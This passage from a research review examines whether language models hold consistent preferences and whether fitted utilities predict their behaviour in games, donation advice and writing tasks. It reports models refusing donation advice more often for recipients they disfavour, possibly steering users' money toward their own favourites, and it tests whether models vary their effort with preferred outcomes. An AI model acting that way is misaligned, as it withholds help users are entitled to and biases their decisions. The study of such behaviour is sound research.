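Averaging over severity groups can create a false ranking in the way just described, because it pools different moral choices. The averages also pool the two presentation orders of the same choice, which can reveal a ranking that position bias had hidden. Suppose a model consistently ranks z as worse than y and y as worse than x, each by a utility gap of 0.3, and gives a bonus of 0.5 to whichever situation comes first.

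| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x before y before z | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 | None: x beats y, y beats z, z beats x |
| Order swapped | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | z, y, x |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 | z, y, x |

Here the cycle is an artefact and the average is correct. Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity and order together, so we can't tell from their published averages how much of the added consistency is real. They have released the probabilities for all 60 sets, so one could find out by correcting for position separately within each severity group.

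### Why did *Utility Engineering* find so few cycles?

Mazeika and colleagues sampled random triples from their 500 outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. Wasson and colleagues found no majority ranking in 24 of 60 sets, but most of the apparent conflict arises because the first result counts triples and the second counts sets. Per triple, Wasson and colleagues' rate of cycles is 1.9 per cent overall, about 1 per cent for DeepSeek and 0.5 per cent for GPT-5.2. If 1 per cent of triples were cyclic, independently of one another, about 30 per cent of sets with 35 triples would contain at least one cycle. Five hundred outcomes form 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1 per cent would mean more than 200,000 cycles.

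The choice of items probably explains much of the remaining difference. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* vary widely, while Wasson and colleagues grouped scenarios of similar severity. Cycles are rare when outcomes are far apart, because noise seldom reverses an easy comparison. For example, a chooser with one fixed ranking and logit noise forms a cycle 0.4 per cent of the time when three outcomes are spaced 3 units of utility apart. When they are spaced 0.3 units apart, it forms a cycle 23 per cent of the time, though its underlying ranking is just as coherent.

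*Utility Engineering* also benefits from averaging, since it combined both orders before looking for cycles. The age of the models is a less likely explanation. More capable models had fewer cycles in *Utility Engineering*, so the newer models in the moral study should have had fewer.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked newer models harder questions, using outcomes from the same list. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers A to B and an improved version, A+, to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. So as an outcome improves, the model should choose it at least as often as before.

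On average, only 59.5 per cent of these seven-point curves never fell. The share was 41 per cent for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time, but their choices between that outcome and others didn't consistently reflect the improvements.

This test is strict because one small dip makes a whole curve fail. The closest non-falling curve still explained 93 per cent of the variation on average, so many of the failures were probably minor. The test can also be lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest scores and some of the flattest curves.

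### Choices on a moral budget

Economists test whether choices are consistent by studying purchases made on a budget. A shopper who buys A when B was affordable reveals a preference for A. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of such preferences leads from A to B, the shopper must never buy B when A was strictly cheaper. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that, by Afriat's theorem, some utility function can account for all the purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP. Economists can therefore run the test without assuming a formula for utility.

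*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted the idea to a moral questionnaire. In October 2024, 39 models rated five statements from 0 to 5, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many. In each of 160 rounds, a model had to choose one of up to 100 complete sets of ratings that met a budget. In one round, for example, each extra point of agreement with withholding the truth might use twice as much of the budget as usual, leaving less for the other statements.

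Seror measured consistency by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. A score of 1 means no shrinking is needed, and the highest score was 0.417. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95 per cent of simulated data sets with random choices, compared with about two expected by chance. Seror concludes that these seven behave as if they had approximately stable moral preferences, but acknowledges that none is rational in the strict sense of GARP.

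Eleven of the models also appear in *Utility Engineering*, so Seror's study is the best evidence that the choice of models doesn't explain the gap. Of those eleven, only Qwen1.5 110B and Llama 3.2 1B were among the seven models that passed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not significantly more consistent than random choice. For Llama 3.1 405B, 88 per cent of the random data sets scored at least as high as the model.

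The task itself is a likely reason for the low scores. Choosing among 100 rows of five numbers is much harder than choosing between A and B, and several models picked "Option 1" every round. Each list was a random sample, so it could also leave out the answers a consistent model would have chosen, which lowers the score. In an earlier experiment that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the same kind of index when it divided a budget between two goods. A consistency score applies to a particular task, so a high score on shopping is little evidence of consistency on moral questions.

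### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that cycles arise because models switch between coherent rankings. They tested seven open-weight models on 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Significant violations remained when they examined one wording and one order at a time, so changes in wording and order can't account for all of them.

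They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models,

P(*i* over *j*) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ)) ],

where πₖ is the share of choices that follow ranking *k*, θᵢₖ is the score of item *i* in that ranking, and αₖ is the chance of a coin flip. On pairs left out of the fit, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking, with some of the largest gains on the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for those dilemmas and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five.

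This result and Wasson and colleagues' finding that only 13 of 60 sets fitted a mixture can both hold for the same model. Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit, while Chawla and colleagues tested only whether several rankings predict better than one.

Several rankings don't necessarily mean that a model has several moral outlooks, because they also appeared for questions of fact. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings of 50 US cities by population placed Denver third, while its main ranking placed it 41st; Denver is 19th. The fitted mixture also doesn't account for the wording or order of the questions, so some of its rankings may reflect those rather than different values.

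### What a failed test rules out

Wasson and colleagues took their probabilities from the first token, so they had to exclude Claude, which doesn't provide them. They also switched reasoning off, so their results may not apply to models that reason before answering. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, reasoning raised the share of consistent curves from 25 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54 to 74 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 41 to 59 per cent for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 80 to 71 per cent for GLM-4.5. Reasoning also made GPT-5.4's choices respond less reliably to the improvements, so some of the gain may come from flatter curves.

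A model may reasonably judge cruelty to an animal to be worse than disloyalty in one pair of scenarios and milder in another. Rankings that differ between severity groups therefore do not violate transitivity, and only cycles within a group are evidence against a consistent ranking. The group rankings may also partly reflect severity rather than principles. People had rated the violations of physical care as more serious than those of loyalty in all six groups, so a model that responded only to severity would also rank physical care above loyalty.

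Andrews proposes using consistency checks like these to evaluate and train models, partly because they need no human labels, but stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible goals. A model that always saves the fewest people has a perfectly consistent ranking, and so does one that always picks the option with the longer description, even though length is morally irrelevant.

Consistent choices don't determine the trade-off rates either. Andrews points out that many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices. In the flood example, the unwavering model's answers fitted any rate between three and four people per lie.

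## Do the estimated values predict what a model does elsewhere?

Researchers usually test fitted utilities on held-out choices in the same format as those used for fitting. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies, or numbers of lives saved in groups defined by religion, country or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and domain.

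Many of these choices were easy to predict. In the religion domain, every model's three best outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three worst saved one, so the rule "save more people" would get many pairs right without any utilities. The test also covers only choices between "A" and "B", so it can't show whether the utilities predict other behavior, such as how a model writes a free answer, advises a user or carries out a task.

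### From "A or B" to free text

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether each answer was the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The largest models named their highest-utility outcome in over 60 per cent of questions, and smaller models did so less often. Guessing among ten possible answers would succeed only 10 per cent of the time, so the utilities do carry over to another answer format. But the questions still ask for a preference, and a model that picks the most famous painting in both formats would also score well.

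In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) found much weaker agreement between models' short and long answers. They gave the stories from *DailyDilemmas* to five families of small models (seven to nine billion parameters). For the short answers, the models picked an action, and a rating system designed for team games divided the credit among the values attached to it. For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

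The two sets of scores correlated only weakly. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences modestly improved the agreement. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than either did with rankings from five.

Noise alone can make such a correlation look weak. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations of each measure with a repeat of itself, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁*r*₂).

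If two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 (invented figures), they would correlate at only 0.55 even if they measured exactly the same preferences. Noise is likely here because there are 301 values, many of them rare. The order of arguments may also reflect what makes an answer readable. The study is therefore good evidence that a value score from short answers is a poor guide to what these small models emphasise in long ones, but weaker evidence that their preferences change with answer length.

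### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han compared answers to 23 general questions with choices in related scenarios. They asked each general question in ten wordings and measured the deviation

D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in general)|,

where each P is the share of answers that follow a given principle. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, two models from early 2025. A model that always endorsed a principle in general would, at that size of deviation, follow it in about 63 per cent of the scenarios.

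In some of these deviations, the model's two answers are consistent. One general question is whether people put attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who must choose between an average-looking woman earning $90,000 and a very attractive one earning $70,000. A model could answer that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the higher earner. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, Nottingham objects to giving the model a human character in this way.

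Other scenarios change the stakes, for example by requiring the sacrifice of two lives when the general question asked about sacrificing one to save five. Suppose a model swerves into bystanders only if doing so saves at least three more people than it kills. It answers yes to the general question. If a car would otherwise kill five pedestrians, and five scenarios vary the number of bystanders from one to five, the model swerves only when there are one or two bystanders. Its choices contradict its general answer in three of the five scenarios, so the deviation is 0.6, although it followed the same rule throughout. A choice model with an attribute for each group's size would predict all six answers.

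### Judging a patient and allocating a kidney

A model's judgement can also fail to predict its decision because the model considers the judgement irrelevant to that decision. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two patients who need the same kidney. They tested seven of the models both with and without reasoning. The patients are identical except that Patient B used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke. The model can give the kidney to Patient A, give it to Patient B or decide randomly.

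In a closely related set of scenarios, models and people rated such patients almost equally responsible for their behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to Patient A, while the models decided randomly in 82.6 per cent of trials. The models also rated deciding by behaviour as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people.

These answers are compatible, because someone can hold a smoker responsible for smoking and still think that this shouldn't affect their medical care. As with the questionnaires, the rating doesn't measure how much weight responsibility has in a choice. Responsibility did have some weight, since the share of trials in which models chose Patient A fell from 24.2 to 7.5 per cent when Patient B had no way of knowing about the health risk.

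To check whether the label "decide randomly" explained the result, the team reworded that option for five of the models.

| Wording of the third option | Share of trials in which models chose it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models are committed to giving both patients an equal chance. The first three rows do show that the exact wording of the lottery option matters little. However, the models still declined to choose most of the time, even though this gives neither patient a chance, so much of the result could come from a reluctance to decide between patients and the rest from a preference for lotteries. The format also contributed, as the share of random allocations fell from 83 to 64 per cent when each question came in a separate conversation.

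The models' written reasoning supports the fairness explanation. The team collected it from five models and looked at the 279 trials in which a model rated Patient B as highly responsible but still chose randomly. In 97 per cent of these, the model acknowledged the responsibility and gave fairness as its reason for setting it aside. The team used a keyword search to get this figure, and the reason a model states may not be what caused its choice.

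A forced choice between Patient A and Patient B would have hidden this reluctance and could have made the fitted weight on responsibility look large.

### Questionnaires, games and donation advice

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares one-off choices with behaviour in games of up to five rounds. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B answered 15 sets of choices about sharing money and protecting the environment, most of them established tests from economics and psychology. The same models then played three games with a scripted partner. In one, a player who contributes a token loses part of it, but the two players together gain. Another is about preventing a shared loss, and the third is about drawing on a limited resource.

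The team described both kinds of choice with one utility function. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

U = *m*[(1 − *a*)X + *a*Y] − *q*|X − Y| + *e*E,

where X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's, and E is the environmental outcome. The weight *a* measures altruism. It was close to one half for all three models in the one-off choices, which means that they valued both payoffs about equally. In every game it was close to zero. The weight on the environment, *e*, was also lower in the games.

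In the final round of all three games, the models still earned more for themselves than the utilities from the one-off choices predicted. There was nothing left to plan for in that round, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that the prompt disclosed the fixed rule the partner followed, so a model might have seen little reason to be generous to the partner.

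Utilities fitted in one game were more useful for predicting a model's moves in another. Abels and colleagues instructed the models to care about particular things, such as their own payoff or the environment. They then used the weights fitted in one game, along with estimates of how the model plans and makes mistakes, to predict its moves in the others without refitting. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as those that assumed the model followed its instructions perfectly. Estimated values can therefore carry over between tasks, at least when the tasks are as similar as these games, which all involve choosing a number from 0 to 10 under stated payoff rules.

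Utilities predict advice particularly well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models which of 72 potential donation recipients they preferred. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the models' preferences correlated with the amounts they recommended at 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice when they liked the recipients less.

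Advising on a donation is very close to stating a preference. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own rankings. But real users do ask for donation advice, and a model could steer money towards the recipients it ranks highly even if it would not work any harder for them.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Slama and colleagues also tested whether a model's preferences affect its accuracy by telling models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, two showed no clear relationship, and one tended to be less accurate. For the model with the strongest positive correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, or about 64 extra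 correct answers out of 9,427. The team found no effect on harder tasks that involved searching the web or breaking into practice computer systems, but it ran too few trials to detect a small one.

Zhou and Ackerman designed a larger test that measured the quality of written work. Their seven models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

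The same procedure also tested other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text written under the first condition, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Wins for the first condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked outcome or treatment at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Plea to make a special effort or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
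| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-ranked outcomes made no clear difference. Their win rate ranged from 47.9 per cent for translations to 53.8 per cent for grant abstracts, and the intervals for all four tasks included 50 per cent. After correcting for the number of tests, none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed an improvement, whereas a plea for effort improved 25 of them. This shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement.

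Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings do not reflect desires that motivate a model, and that a disturbing ranking is therefore not necessarily a safety concern. They checked several objections. A larger gap in utility did not reliably lead to more wins, as each extra unit multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. They did not test the strongest models available because of the cost.

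Their conclusion about motivation is well supported for these writing tasks. Their conclusion about safety is weaker, because biased donation advice can do harm even if the model isn't motivated to help anyone in particular.

### Four explanations of the gap

Utilities may fail to predict work for several reasons, and each reason implies a different result in further experiments.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
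|---|---|
| The utilities describe only answers to such questions | They fail to predict work even when the model's own actions decide which outcome happens |
| The task gives the model no reason to act on them | They predict actions once those actions clearly decide the outcome |
| Training to do every task well hides them | They have more effect in models with less of this training, and in decisions where either option counts as good work |
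| The measure of behaviour is too coarse | More data reveal a small effect in the same direction across models, and it grows with the utility gap |

The donation results fit the idea that the utilities describe only one kind of answer that a model gives, since the rankings predicted advice almost perfectly but barely predicted work. The game results fit it less well, because the weights did describe actions with consequences inside the game, although researchers had to estimate those weights from similar actions.

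A model may also have little to gain by working harder. If it wants the funded outcome, the benefit of extra effort is roughly

chance that the sponsor pays × increase in the chance of winning × utility of the outcome.

Suppose the model thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the sponsor exists and that effort raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The median gap of 2.3 units between high- and low-ranked outcomes then shrinks to 0.023 units. Researchers could ask the model for these probabilities directly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely the unknown facts are and what it would decide, then fit a choice model to estimate how it weighs the possible outcomes.

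Harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the writing, so the sponsor did affect the models' work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a learned reluctance to assist with harm could lower the quality even if the models weren't weighing outcomes. A better test would give a model a fixed amount of working time to divide between two reports that fund different causes. If the model spends more time on the report that funds the cause it ranks higher, the utilities describe its behavior as well as its answers.

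Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the influence of models' preferences. In the simplest version of this idea, the models always do their best, but that can't be right because pleading for more effort worked. Training could still have taught them to work to the same standard whoever benefits. Donation advice fits this explanation because recommending either recipient can count as good help. Comparing one model's results on the writing test before and after helpfulness training would be more informative than comparing different companies' models.

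The measure is coarse, but it could have missed only a small effect. The judges declared a tie in 4,535 of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes, which left 3,865 with a winner. A researcher would need about 13,600 comparisons with a winner to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 51.2 per cent from 50 per cent. There are two hints of an effect that small. Grant abstracts were about five words longer when the outcome was high-ranked, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested. The win rate was also highest, at 57.3 per cent, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, but it did not rise steadily across the other nine tenths.
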